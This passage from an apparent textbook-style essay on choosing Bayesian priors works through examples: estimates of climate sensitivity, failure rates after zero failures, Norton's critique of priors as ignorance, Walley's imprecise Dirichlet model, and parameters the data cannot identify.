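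### What a flat prior does to a noisy estimate

Flat priors can mislead even when nobody disputes the scale. Suppose a study estimates an effect at one standard error above zero. With a flat prior, the posterior is a normal curve centred on the estimate, with 84% of its area above zero. Gelman has warned against taking this figure at face value. It amounts to odds of more than 5 to 1 that the effect is positive, yet if there were no effect, about a third of studies would produce an estimate at least this far from zero in either direction.

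A prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ shows where the confidence comes from. If the estimate is y and its standard error is s,

posterior mean = y × τ² ÷ (τ² + s²).

A flat prior is the limit of a normal prior centered on zero as its standard deviation, τ, grows, so it treats an effect of a thousand standard errors as being as plausible as an effect of one. When an estimate is one standard error (s) above zero, a flat prior gives an 84% probability that the effect is positive. If effects in the field are typically about half a standard error in size (τ = s/2), that probability falls to 67% and the posterior mean falls to a fifth of the estimate.

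Gelman's other warning concerns the survey on beautiful parents. The observed difference in the proportion of girls between attractive parents and other parents was 0.08, with a standard error of about 0.03. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.003 shrinks that difference to 0.0008, and the probability that attractive parents have more girls is only about 60%.

### Using what is already known

The prior for the sex ratio came from birth records, and the prior for the falling stone came from data on heights. Where such earlier evidence exists and bears directly on the quantity, leaving it out is hard to justify. But if the analyst bases the prior on measurements that also enter the likelihood, those measurements are counted twice and the posterior will be too narrow.

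When earlier evidence is vague, many statisticians use a weakly informative prior, which is deliberately wider than their real opinion but gives little probability to values almost nobody would defend. For climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, Annan and Hargreaves tried half of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very long tails. They set it so that half the probability lay above 5 °C. The density falls only as 1/S² at high values of the sensitivity S, so the prior doesn't rule them out.

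In a blog discussion, *Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity* (2015), a reader asked whether anyone truly believed, before running a model, that a climate sensitivity between 10 and 20 °C was plausible. If not, the reader argued, that range should have less probability than the range from 0 to 10 °C. The reader thought most people could roughly accept a Cauchy prior, perhaps with its spread increased by half to make it less controversial.

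Weakly informative priors still involve judgement, and two sensible people may choose different ones. They can report their answers side by side, or work with a set of priors at once. The choice can matter a lot. In the dispute over climate sensitivity, researchers for years used similar evidence and got very different upper limits.

### Climate sensitivity on two scales

In the simplest model of the climate, a doubling of carbon dioxide adds F watts of heating to each square metre of the Earth. For every degree that the planet warms, it sends an extra λ watts per square metre back to space. Climate scientists call λ the feedback parameter and usually write it as a negative number; here it is positive. Warming stops when the extra heat leaving the planet balances the extra heating, so climate sensitivity is

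S = F ÷ λ.

The forcing F is fairly well known, at about 4 watts per square metre, and most of the uncertainty is in λ. Since λ = F/S, the derivative of λ with respect to S has size F/S², so a flat prior on λ gives S a density proportional to 1/S². Under that prior, the probability halves from each of the ranges 1 to 2 °C, 2 to 4 °C and 4 to 8 °C to the next. Under a flat prior on S, it doubles.

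The table shows how several priors distribute probability before any data come in. Annan and Hargreaves used limits of 0.37 and 10 for both S and λ, with F at 3.7, so that the two flat priors cover the same range of sensitivities.

| Prior | S below 1 °C | S from 1 to 6 °C | S above 6 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on S, 0 to 20 °C | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| Flat on S, 0.37 to 10 °C | 7% | 52% | 42% |
| Log-uniform, 0.37 to 10 °C | 30% | 54% | 15% |
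| Flat on λ, same limits | 65% | 32% | 3% |
| Half-Cauchy on S | 13% | 43% | 44% |

None of these priors is neutral. Before any data are used, a flat prior on S up to 20 °C gives a 70% chance of warming above 6 °C, while a flat prior on λ gives a 65% chance of warming below 1 °C. The half-Cauchy prior also puts a lot of probability above 6 °C, but its density falls as S rises.

The effect on a posterior depends on how well the evidence rules out values of λ close to zero. An assessment by Steven Sherwood and colleagues (2020) used knowledge of individual processes, such as cloud changes, to put λ at 1.30 with a standard deviation of 0.44. If F is exactly 4, the same normal likelihood gives these results:

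| Prior | Median S | Chance that S exceeds 6 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Flat on λ | 3.1 °C | 7% |
| Half-Cauchy on S | 3.7 °C | 17% |
| Flat on S, up to 20 °C | 4.6 °C | 35% |
| Flat on S, up to 100 °C | 6.8 °C | 54% |

As S grows without limit, λ approaches zero, and the likelihood settles at 1.3% of its highest value rather than falling to zero. Under a flat prior on S, this small likelihood adds up over an enormous range of temperatures. Without a ceiling on S there would be no posterior, as with the captured tank. The choice of ceiling determines the answer in the last two rows.

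### The case for the flat prior, and the reply

*Constraining climate forecasts* (Frame, Booth and colleagues, 2005) showed that any probabilistic estimate of climate sensitivity depends critically on the investigators' prior assumptions. *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (Lewis, 2014) traces this work to a talk by David Frame and Myles Allen at a 2004 workshop of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where they pointed out that every study of climate sensitivity could be put in Bayesian form, even if it had not been presented that way.

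Frame and colleagues proposed choosing the prior by the purpose of the forecast, making it flat on whatever quantity is being forecast. For forecasts of warming during this century, this approach gave an 80% range for S of 1.4 to 4.1 °C, with a median of 2.4 °C. For estimates of S itself, a flat prior on S gave a 95% upper limit of 11.6 °C.

This rule has some merit because it takes the choice away from individual researchers, who might otherwise pick a prior that gives the answer they expect. It is also meant to answer a reasonable question, which is what we can learn about S from a study if we knew nothing about S before. In the blog post, Annan welcomed the demonstration that priors matter but rejected the rule, partly because of the conflict between X and X⁴. Annan also thought that users want an estimate based on everything scientists know, and that a flat prior amounts to a definite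 belief. A flat prior makes a sensitivity between 10 and 20 °C ten times as probable as one between 2.5 and 3.5 °C.

Annan and Hargreaves developed the criticism in 2011, when many published estimates put the chance of a sensitivity above 6 °C at more than 5%. They argued that the flat prior could not give usable results, and that with reasonable assumptions the 95% upper limit was close to 4 °C. In their 2020 paper they added that a prior flat on λ represents ignorance no better than one flat on S. They also found that some studies that never mention a prior give results that match those of a Bayesian analysis with an unusual prior.

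In *Correction to: “Constraining climate forecasts”* (2014), Frame and colleagues acknowledged an error that Lewis had pointed out. They had used a histogram of sampled values where they needed a likelihood. After they fixed this and a smaller error, the upper limit with the flat prior on S rose from 11.6 to 14.5 °C, but their conclusion about the importance of priors still held. The choice of prior can change the limit even more than these corrections did.

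Another early study shows the effect of changing only the prior. According to the climate website Skeptical Science, Forest and colleagues estimated a range of 2.1 to 8.9 °C, which narrowed to 1.9 to 4.7 °C with a prior based on expert opinion. The lower limit barely moved because the data already made low values unlikely. Lewis later obtained 1.0 to 3.0 °C, but he had also changed the method and added six more years of data, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the prior.

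### Several lines of evidence

On its own, warming since the nineteenth century is thin evidence about S. Marvel and Webb (2025) give the figures that Sherwood and colleagues used in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth’s climate sensitivity*. The planet has warmed by about 1.03 °C and is still absorbing 0.6 watts per square metre more than it sends out. The change in forcing over the period has a median of 1.83 watts per square metre, with a 90% range from −0.03 to 2.71. The range is wide because nobody knows precisely how much aerosols, small particles that mostly reflect sunlight, have cooled the planet.

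If the feedback has stayed constant, then

S = 4.0 × 1.03 ÷ (forcing − 0.6).

The median forcing gives a sensitivity of 3.3 °C, and the top of the forcing range gives 2.0 °C. A forcing of 1.0 gives more than 10 °C, and S grows without limit as the forcing falls towards 0.6. The historical record is therefore strong evidence against very low sensitivities but only weak evidence against very high ones, where a flat prior on S distorts the result most.

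Sherwood and colleagues combined this record with two other kinds of evidence, knowledge of physical processes and reconstructions of past climates. If the errors in these lines of evidence are independent, their likelihoods multiply:

posterior ∝ prior × L(processes) × L(historical record) × L(past climates).

A high climate sensitivity can be compatible with the historical record and still have a very low likelihood given the ice-age data. With a prior flat on λ, the combined analysis gave a median of 3.1 °C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. The IPCC adopted roughly this range in its 2021 report.

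Combining the evidence also greatly reduced the influence of the prior. *Comment on “Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?”* (Lewis, 2025) compares results from the historical record alone. Sherwood and colleagues used a flat prior on S up to 20 °C and obtained a median of 8.5 °C and a 95% upper limit of 18.6 °C. Lewis used the same inputs with a Jeffreys prior and a corrected likelihood, and obtained 4.2 and 13.7 °C. The correction made high values more likely, so the change of prior accounts for more than the full drop. When all the evidence was combined, replacing the prior flat on λ with a Jeffreys prior moved the upper limit by only 0.2 °C.

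### Separating the prior from the inputs

In 2022, Lewis, an independent researcher, reanalysed the 2020 assessment by Sherwood and colleagues. The reanalysis used the same equations, but with a Jeffreys prior computed for all the evidence at once and new values for many of the inputs. The median estimate of climate sensitivity fell to 2.16 °C, and the 90% range fell to 1.55–3.2 °C. The probability of a sensitivity below 2.3 °C rose from 5% to more than 50%.

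Sherwood and Chris Forest criticised the reanalysis in a 2024 opinion article, and Lewis replied with *Comment on "Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"* (2025). In the journal's published discussion of the draft, Sherwood wrote that the narrowing came mainly from a prior that most of the field does not accept, and he attributed the lower estimate to a one-sided reading of the evidence. He asked Lewis to show how much each change had contributed, and Lewis added a table of these contributions to the final version. The table below merges some of its rows.

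| Changes, added one after another | 5% limit | Median | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues' main result | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Jeffreys prior and corrected likelihoods | 2.3 | 3.23 | 5.05 |
| Rescaled forcing from carbon dioxide, and related changes | 1.95 | 2.82 | 4.35 |
| IPCC's 2021 figures for past warming and most forcings | 1.85 | 2.64 | 4.1 |
| New inputs for the last ice age | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
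| New inputs for a warm period about 3 million years ago | 1.65 | 2.36 | 3.65 |
| New values for process feedbacks, mainly clouds | 1.55 | 2.19 | 3.3 |
| New values for historical warming patterns and aerosols | 1.55 | 2.16 | 3.2 |

The second row settles the dispute over the prior. With Sherwood and colleagues' inputs, the new prior and the corrected likelihoods widened the range and raised it slightly, each contributing about half of the change. Lewis isolated the effect of the prior in his reply to Sherwood. With the corrected likelihoods, the 90% range was 2.25 to 4.85 °C under the old prior and 2.3 to 5.05 °C under the new one. These are Lewis's own calculations, but Sherwood offered no others, and they show the opposite of what Lewis had said about the prior. The inputs caused the whole fall in the median, from 3.23 to 2.16 °C.

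Arguing about priors cannot establish whether the new inputs are better. The largest step in the table, 38% of the fall, comes from rescaling the forcing and making the changes that go with it. In most climate models λ weakens as the planet warms, so a straight line fitted to 150 years of simulated warming underestimates the initial forcing. Lewis argues that because the assessment defines λ by the slope of such a line, it must also use the lower forcing that the line implies, about 0.86 times the actual value.

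Sherwood replied that the assessment had inferred both quantities from equilibrium responses, and that the rescaling would make them inconsistent. As a check, he noted that the assessment's process evidence gave a sensitivity of about 3.1 °C, close to the climate models' median, as expected when feedbacks and forcing are similar. Lewis repeated the check with different averages for the models' feedbacks and found that it supported the lower figure. The journal's anonymous referee, who was sympathetic to Lewis, thought the exchange lacked the detail needed to resolve Lewis's claims of error.

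Lewis concedes more doubt about clouds and aerosols, and also treats the historical pattern of warming as open to debate. The pattern matters because λ depends on which parts of the ocean warm most. Restoring all three inputs to their earlier values gives a median of 2.34 °C and a range of 1.65 to 3.6 °C, so most of the fall remains. But this calculation keeps the rescaled forcing. If Sherwood is right about the rescaling, a large part of the fall disappears, although the exact share depends on the order of the changes.

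Sherwood also objected that Lewis had adopted the IPCC's newer figures where they lowered the estimate but not where they would have raised it. Lewis answered that each choice should be judged on its own merits, and defended them one by one. Choosing among published inputs takes judgement, as choosing a prior does, and a Jeffreys prior does not protect against bias in the choice of inputs.

The two sides also disagree about what the probabilities are for. According to Lewis, Sherwood and Forest think probability is most useful as a measure of what someone expects. Lewis thinks scientific ranges must be calibrated, and that scientists' expectations rest largely on evidence already included in the likelihood. Annan and Hargreaves object that a Jeffreys prior gives no probability to possibilities that the observations tell us nothing about, and that our inability to observe something is no reason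 to rule it out. This argument has little effect on the numbers for the combined evidence, but it would matter much more to someone who had only the historical record.

### Evidence, structure and prior in one ice age

Marvel and Webb, who both worked on the 2020 assessment, use the last ice age to show how choices other than the prior on λ can change the answer. About 21,000 years ago, the planet had large ice sheets and less carbon dioxide in the air. Sherwood and colleagues put the cooling at 5 °C, with a 95% range of 3 to 7 °C. A 2020 study by Tierney and colleagues put it at 6.1 °C, with a range of only 5.7 to 6.5 °C, and estimated a smaller change in forcing.

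With the same simple model and the same flat prior on λ, the first set of estimates gives a 90% range for S of 1.17 to 3.69 °C, and the second gives 2.61 to 4.72 °C. Marvel and Webb caution that the second set may be too cold and too confident, because it relied on a prior from a single climate model. A prior used to produce the input estimates can thus affect the result for climate sensitivity.

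Even a summary of published measurements depends on prior assumptions. Marvel and Webb combined many estimates of the ice-age cooling in two ways. In one, they assumed that every study measured the same quantity and differed only through random error, which gave a 90% range of 4.5 to 4.8 °C. In the other, they allowed the studies to differ because of their methods as well, and the range was 4.8 to 5.9 °C. The first assumption is a prior that gives zero probability to differences between methods, and it makes the range less than a third as wide.

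The structure of the model matters as well. The simple model assumes that λ was the same in the ice age as it will be in a warmer future. Marvel and Webb consider an alternative in which λ changes with temperature at a rate α:

0 = ΔF + λΔT + (α/2)ΔT².

Here ΔF and ΔT are the changes in forcing and temperature, and λ is negative under the usual sign convention. Sherwood and colleagues' central estimates for the ice age are −8.43 watts per square metre and −5 °C. If α is zero, λ is −1.69 and S is about 2.4 °C. If α is 0.1, λ is −1.44 and S is about 2.8 °C. The temperature and forcing of a single cold period are not enough to determine both λ and α. With flat priors on both, much of the posterior lies at values that few climate scientists would accept, including negative sensitivities. Sherwood and colleagues based their prior for α on published research, centring it on 0.1 with a standard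 deviation of 0.1, and this narrowed the result considerably.

Adding another line of evidence can hide a problem of this kind. Marvel and Webb point out that when two lines of evidence disagree, multiplying their likelihoods can still give a narrow posterior in the small region where they overlap. With two normal likelihoods of equal width, the combined curve is about 30% narrower than either, however far apart their centres are. The disagreement may mean that the two lines measure different things. For Sherwood and colleagues' estimates, letting λ vary with temperature brought the ice-age evidence closer to the historical record, with a Bayes factor of 1.33 in favour of the more complex model. For Tierney and colleagues' estimates, the factor was 0.93, slightly in favour of the simpler model. Both factors are too close to 1 to give someone with no prior preference a good reason to choose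 either model.

Marvel and Webb recommend that future assessments agree on a model, or on a weighted list of models, before asking experts for their priors on its parameters. In one of their examples, two hypothetical experts with different but broad priors on λ reach nearly the same posterior after updating on Sherwood and colleagues' evidence. Another expert starts out almost certain that λ is close to −3, which implies a sensitivity of about 1.3 °C, and the same evidence barely changes that opinion. If the assessment first weights the experts equally, then reweights them by how well their priors predicted the evidence, the confident expert has almost no influence on the combined result.

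## Using a set of priors to state ignorance

An engineer tests a new kind of valve 20 times, and it never fails. The engineer has no records of similar valves and wants to estimate θ, the chance that the valve fails on any one use. If that chance is constant and the trials are independent, the likelihood is (1−θ)^20. It falls from 1 at θ = 0 to 0.12 at θ = 0.1, and to about one in a million at θ = 0.5.

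### No failures in twenty trials

With a flat prior, the posterior is Beta(1,21) and the expected failure rate is 1/22, or 4.5%. This is Laplace's rule of succession again, which gives the next trial a 21/22 chance of success. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½,½), gives an expected failure rate of 2.4%. A third default, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, is the improper prior Beta(0,0). It adds no imaginary trials, so after a mixture of failures and successes the expected rate equals the observed share of failures. After 20 successes and no failures, though, the posterior would be proportional to (1−θ)^19/θ. The area under this curve is infinite near zero, so there is no posterior.

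The rule of three needs no prior. It approximates the failure rate θ at which 20 successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1−θ)^20 = 0.05 gives 13.9%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the answer for n trials is roughly 3/n, or 15% here. This is an upper limit, so we should compare it with the posteriors' upper limits, not their expected rates. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that among the common default priors only the flat prior and one of Zellner's agree with the rule.

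The same three statisticians had already compared default priors for this situation in *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008). According to Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, they criticised Beta priors with a parameter below 1, especially one close to 0, because such priors affect the posterior too much. Beta(a, a) with a tiny a puts nearly all its probability very close to 0 and 1. A single successful trial removes the part close to 1 and leaves the analyst almost certain that the valve practically never fails.

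Kerman thinks the flat prior is itself biased. After one failure in a large number of trials, this prior puts 74% of the posterior probability above the observed failure rate. Kerman's alternative, Beta(⅓,⅓), splits the posterior probability almost evenly around the observed rate, but only when the trials include at least one failure and one success.

Another objection to the flat prior is that it gives too little probability to long runs of success. After 20 successes, the probability that the next m trials will all succeed is 21/(21+m), which is 51% for another 20 trials, 2% for another 1,000, and zero for the claim that the valve will never fail. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) quotes Jeffreys's complaint that the low confidence implied by Laplace's rule "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". The remedy is to give θ = 0 its own prior probability,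 and *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2024) proposes a way to do this. Suppose the engineer gives half the prior probability to θ = 0 and spreads the other half evenly. The 20 successes then give a Bayes factor of 21 in favour of zero, which makes it 95% probable that the valve never fails.

| Prior | Expected failure rate | 95% upper limit | Chance that the rate exceeds 1% |
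|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4.5% | 13.3% | 81% |
| Jeffreys | 2.4% | 9.0% | 52% |
| Beta(⅓,⅓) | 1.6% | 7.1% | 38% |
| Half on exactly zero, half flat | 0.2% | 0% | 4% |
| Haldane | none | none | none |

All the posteriors in the table use the same likelihood and make a failure rate above 20% very unlikely. They differ at low rates, where the likelihood is nearly flat. The Bayes factor for a rate of 1 in 10,000 over a rate of 1 in 100 is only 1.2, so the posterior odds between those two rates are close to the prior odds.

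Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that the usual default priors are not really uninformative when there have been no events, and recommend using whatever is known. In their example, the standard contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients to receive a new agent has reacted. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Winkler and colleagues instead used a prior centred on the old risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk was less than five times as high, and got an upper limit of 0.11%. When they varied the weight of the prior from 1 to 5,000 imaginary patients, the limit never rose above 0.4%.

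### Why Norton thinks ignorance is not a probability

An engineer who has nothing to compare the valve with can't follow this advice. Norton argues in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008) that no prior can describe that engineer's state of knowledge.

One of Norton's arguments uses an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. If we treat the three as equally probable, France gets 1/3. If we list the possibilities as France and the British Isles, France gets 1/2. People usually blame the principle of indifference for this contradiction. Norton keeps the principle and gives up the assumption that degrees of belief are probabilities. France then gets the same degree of belief on both lists, and Great Britain and the British Isles each get that degree too, although one is part of the other. Probabilities can't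 behave this way, because the probability of the British Isles is the sum of the probabilities of its parts.

The other argument uses denials. Imagine that every statement about the valve arrives in code, and we discover that we have been using a code book that swaps each statement with its denial. If we know nothing about the valve, the discovery should not change how strongly we believe any of them. A statement and its denial must therefore have the same degree of belief, which we can write in square brackets. A statement also can't have a higher degree than something it implies. Applied to the failure rate, these two conditions give

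[below 10%] = [10% or more] ≤ [1% or more] = [below 1%] ≤ [below 10%].

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all four degrees are equal. If they were probabilities, each would be one half, which would leave no probability for rates between 1% and 10%. The same reasoning works for any other pair of rates. Norton concludes that in complete ignorance every statement that could be true or false gets the same degree of belief, I, which is not a probability.

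In *Cosmic Confusions* (2010), Norton restates the argument in terms of evidence. A lack of support for a claim differs from support for its denial, and a single probability can't show the difference. Suppose there are other universes, and we have no information about the value of Planck's constant in them. We then have no reason to think that it lies in a particular small interval and no reason to think that it doesn't. If we instead know that a random process sets the constant and spreads it over a wide range, we have good evidence that it lies outside the interval. An analyst who represents the first situation with a widely spread prior gives the interval a low probability in both situations.

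The same problem arises with the valve. Before any trials, the flat prior gives a 99% chance that the failure rate exceeds 1%. This would be the right figure for a valve picked at random from a catalogue in which 99% of designs fail more than 1% of the time, but an engineer with no records has no evidence for it. After 20 trials without a failure, the figure is still 81%, which a reader could easily take as a warning about the valve.

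Norton uses the term "inductive disjunctive fallacy" for adding up many small probabilities that only stood for ignorance and treating the total as strong support. One of his examples is Peter van Inwagen's answer to why anything exists. Van Inwagen assumes that one possible world contains nothing, that infinitely many contain something, and that all are equally probable, so the probability that nothing exists is zero. He suspected that something was wrong with the argument and asked to be told what.

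Norton accepts probabilities that rest on facts about how outcomes arise, such as the decay of radioactive atoms. This helps distinguish the captured tank problem from the doomsday argument, which uses the same mathematics. If a process has lasted t years out of an unknown total T, and we are equally likely to find ourselves at any point in it, the likelihood of t is 1/T and short totals gain support. The 1/N likelihood for tanks described, at least roughly, how captures happened, but nobody knows of a process that places observers at random in the history of the universe. Norton argues that the 1/T appears only because probabilities must add up to 1, so spreading them over a longer history makes each year less probable.

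The argument is strong against anyone who presents a flat or Jeffreys prior as a neutral description of having no evidence. It applies less often than it might seem, because few people are completely ignorant. Even the engineer knows that the trials tested one valve under similar conditions. Norton also acknowledges that complete ignorance, the state labelled I, is hard to update by Bayesian methods, so someone who starts there still needs another way to learn from 20 trials.

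### Walley's range of answers

Imprecise probability replaces the single prior with a set of priors. The analyst updates every prior by Bayes' rule and reports the range of answers. Peter Walley introduced a widely used version, the imprecise Dirichlet model, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996).

For a quantity with two outcomes, the model uses Beta priors. Let s be the number of imaginary trials in the prior and t the prior's expected failure rate, so that the prior is Beta(st, s(1−t)). After k failures in n trials, the formula used earlier for the coin gives an expected rate of

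(k + st) ÷ (n + s).

Walley fixes s but lets t take every value between 0 and 1. Before any trials the expected rate is t itself, so the range runs from 0 to 1 and the analyst has no opinion about the next trial. Afterwards the range runs

from k ÷ (n + s) to (k + s) ÷ (n + s).

With s = 2 and no failures in 20 trials, the expected failure rate lies between 0 and 2/22, or 9.1%. The flat prior, which is the member of the set with t = ½, gives the midpoint, 4.5%. After a single successful trial, the chance of another success is between 1/3 and 1. The width of the range is s/(n+s), which shrinks as trials accumulate and measures how much the estimate still depends on the choice of prior.

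The same set of priors gives different ranges for different questions. For the valve's 95% upper limit, the range is 0 to about 21%, so the most pessimistic prior gives a higher limit than the rule of three does.

Walley wanted to avoid the problem that Keynes's example illustrates, in which the answer depends on how the possibilities are listed. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) introduces Walley's method with an example in which someone draws marbles from a bag with unknown contents. The draws are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and the question is how likely red is on a later draw. A flat prior gives 2/8, or 25%, if the analyst lists only "red" and "not red", but 2/10, or 20%, if the list is red, blue, green and "any other colour". Walley's model with s = 2 gives a range of 1/8 to 3/8 for either list.

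### Why total ignorance cannot learn

The answer depends on s, which is fixed while t varies. The table shows the upper end of the expected failure rate when every trial has succeeded. The lower end is 0 in every case.

| Imaginary trials (s) | No trials | 1 trial | 20 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% | 9.1% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 100% | 95% | 50% | 2.0% |
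| 2,000 | 100% | 99.95% | 99% | 67% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the analyst sets no limit on s, the range of expected rates never narrows, and the analyst learns nothing about the next trial, however many trials there have been. For any number of trials, we can choose an s large enough to keep the expected rate close to t. This is true even when the results are mixed, because k/(n+s) goes to 0 and (k+s)/(n+s) goes to 1 as s grows. Enough trials would outweigh any single prior in the set, but no finite number is enough to outweigh all of them.

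The trials still contain information. Twenty successes multiply the odds of a 1% failure rate against a 50% rate by about 860,000, whatever the starting odds were. But if the analyst sets no limit on the starting odds, the final odds could still be anything. To learn from the data, the analyst has to rule out some priors before seeing the data.

Choosing s = 2 rules out many priors. It gives 20 trials ten times the weight of any prior opinion about the valve. Requiring the range to include the expected rates from the familiar default priors doesn't decide between s = 1 and s = 2, because both give ranges that include the rates from the flat and Jeffreys priors, and the rate from the Haldane prior when that rate exists. Records of how much failure rates vary among valves could justify a particular value of s, but an engineer with such records would not be ignorant.

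Coolen and Augustin proposed another model in 2005 that gives lower and upper probabilities without assuming how many categories there are. They say it avoids some of the disadvantages of Walley's model, though it applies to fewer problems. Any method of this kind needs some assumption that connects past trials to future ones.

### Objections to sets, and a defence

*The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) defends sets of priors as a way to answer Norton while remaining broadly Bayesian. Unlike a single prior, a set distinguishes having no evidence about a claim from having strong evidence against it. With no evidence, the set gives a range of 0 to 1 for both the claim and its denial. With strong evidence against the claim, the ranges might be 0 to 0.05 for the claim and 0.95 to 1 for its denial.

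Norton had already rejected sets of priors in *Ignorance and Indifference*. He objects that they use probabilities, which add up, to imitate a state in which degrees of belief don't. He also argues that ignorance should stay the same when we swap every claim with its denial, but after the swap the numbers in each distribution no longer add up as probabilities must. Benétreau-Dupin replies that this requirement needs to be reformulated or abandoned. That seems a small concession, because the ranges for uncertain claims stay the same after the swap, and the ranges are what an analyst reports.

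Dilation is a more awkward problem. Suppose a referee tosses a fair coin and a second coin about which we know nothing, and tells us only whether they landed the same way. Beforehand, every prior in our set gives the fair coin a probability of ½ of having landed heads. Let b be the probability that the second coin landed heads. The chance that both landed heads is b/2, and the chance that they matched is

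b/2 + (1−b)/2 = ½.

If the referee reports a match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is therefore b, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the referee reports a mismatch, the probability is 1−b, which could also be anything from 0 to 1. So we know in advance that either report will turn an exact opinion into complete uncertainty.

Under each prior, the possible posteriors still average to ½. The range widens because the meaning of the report depends on b, and we know nothing about b. This is a reasonable description of the evidence but a strange guide to action. Suppose someone offers a bet that wins £2 if the fair coin landed heads and loses £1 if it didn't. Before the report, the bet is favourable under every prior in the set. After either report, it is unfavourable under some of them. People who accept only bets that are favourable under every prior would want to avoid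 hearing the report, even though it is free.

### Belief, and the need for one number

Subjective Bayesians hold that a prior states what a particular person believes, so they reject the demand that it represent an absence of evidence. Two engineers may start with different priors and hope that enough shared evidence will bring their beliefs closer together.

Norton replies that an arbitrary opinion can survive into the posterior probabilities. Suppose a quantity has infinitely many possible values, and someone with no information gives one of them a prior probability of 0.00095 and another 0.00005. Evidence then rules out every value except these two. The posterior probabilities are 95% and 5%, although no observation favoured one value over the other. The 95% may be an honest report of that person's belief, but readers usually want to know what the evidence supports.

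The subjective Bayesian's better argument is that decisions often need a single number. Suppose a valve failure costs £1,000, and an inspection that would prevent it costs £30. The inspection is worthwhile if the chance of failure on the next use is more than 3%. The engineer should inspect under the flat prior, which gives 4.5%, but not under the Jeffreys prior, which gives 2.4%. Walley's range of 0 to 9.1% includes values on both sides of 3%, so it doesn't determine whether to inspect. If the inspection cost £100, however, the threshold would be 10%, and the engineer should not inspect under any prior in the set, so the choice of prior wouldn't matter.

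When the range doesn't settle a decision, an engineer who acts on its upper end to be safe is in effect choosing the prior of someone who expected the valve to fail almost every time. Acting on the upper end may also not be safe, as Winkler and colleagues learned from a case in one of their families. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affected about 1 baby in 250,000, and the test detected nearly all cases. The chance that Casey had it depended on the test's false positive rate, and the programme had not yet recorded a false positive.

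If the false positive rate was zero, Casey certainly had the disorder. If it was at the upper limit from the rule of three, 3/13,000, the chance was about 2%. The "cautious" estimate of the test's error rate therefore made the child's illness look least likely. Winkler and colleagues consulted medical experts and chose a Beta(1,999) prior, which gave an expected false positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3% chance that Casey had the disorder.

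Walley's model with s = 2 puts the expected false positive rate between 0 and 2 in 13,002, so the chance that Casey had the disorder could be anything from 2.5% to 100%. This range shows how little anyone could infer from the 13,000 negative results about a baby who had tested positive. The figure of 5.3% depended on the experts' knowledge of the test, and a doctor deciding how to treat Casey would have had good reason to ask how they arrived at that figure.

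## Finding the quantities the data cannot reach

The 13,000 screening results left the false positive rate of Casey's test uncertain, but a few million more would have settled it. Other quantities stay uncertain no matter how much data of the same kind we collect. Suppose a kitchen scale shows that a full jar of jam weighs 700 grams. Weighing it a thousand times would give us a very accurate total, but we still wouldn't know how much of that weight is jam and how much is the jar.

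The weight of the jam is a non-identified parameter. Different values of it predict the same data, so no amount of that kind of data could determine it. More observations solve the problem of thin data but not non-identification, and an analyst can't tell the two problems apart from a single posterior.

### Looking for values that predict the same data

*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) gives the standard definition. Two settings of a model's parameters are observationally equivalent if they give every possible set of data the same probability. The data can identify a quantity only if its value is the same in all equivalent settings. To show that a quantity is not identified, we therefore need only find two settings that predict the same data but give it different values. In the jam example, one such pair is a 300-gram jar with 400 grams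 of jam and a 400-gram jar with 300 grams.

A useful first check is to count the model's unknowns and the measurable features of the data. If there are more unknowns than features, the data usually can't determine all the unknowns. But a model can pass this check and still have an unknown that the data can't determine. San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, consider measurements that scatter around |a|, the size of a number a without its sign. There is one unknown and one measurable average, but no amount of data can show whether a is 3 or −3.

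In a complicated model, equivalent parameter settings may be hard to find by hand. An analyst can instead simulate larger and larger data sets and compute the posterior for each. If the width of a parameter's posterior levels off well above zero, that parameter is probably non-identified.

### What a proper prior buys

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, pointed out that a Bayesian analysis of a nonidentified model is always possible if all the parameters have a proper prior, one whose total probability is 1. For some quantities, however, the posterior is identical to the prior.

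Suppose each measurement equals the sum of two unknowns, a and b, plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The priors for a and b are independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the standard deviation of three quantities as measurements accumulate.

| Measurements | a+b | a | a−b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 1.41 |
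| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

Suppose unlimited data fix a+b at 2. We can write a as half the sum plus half the difference:

a = (a+b)/2 + (a−b)/2.

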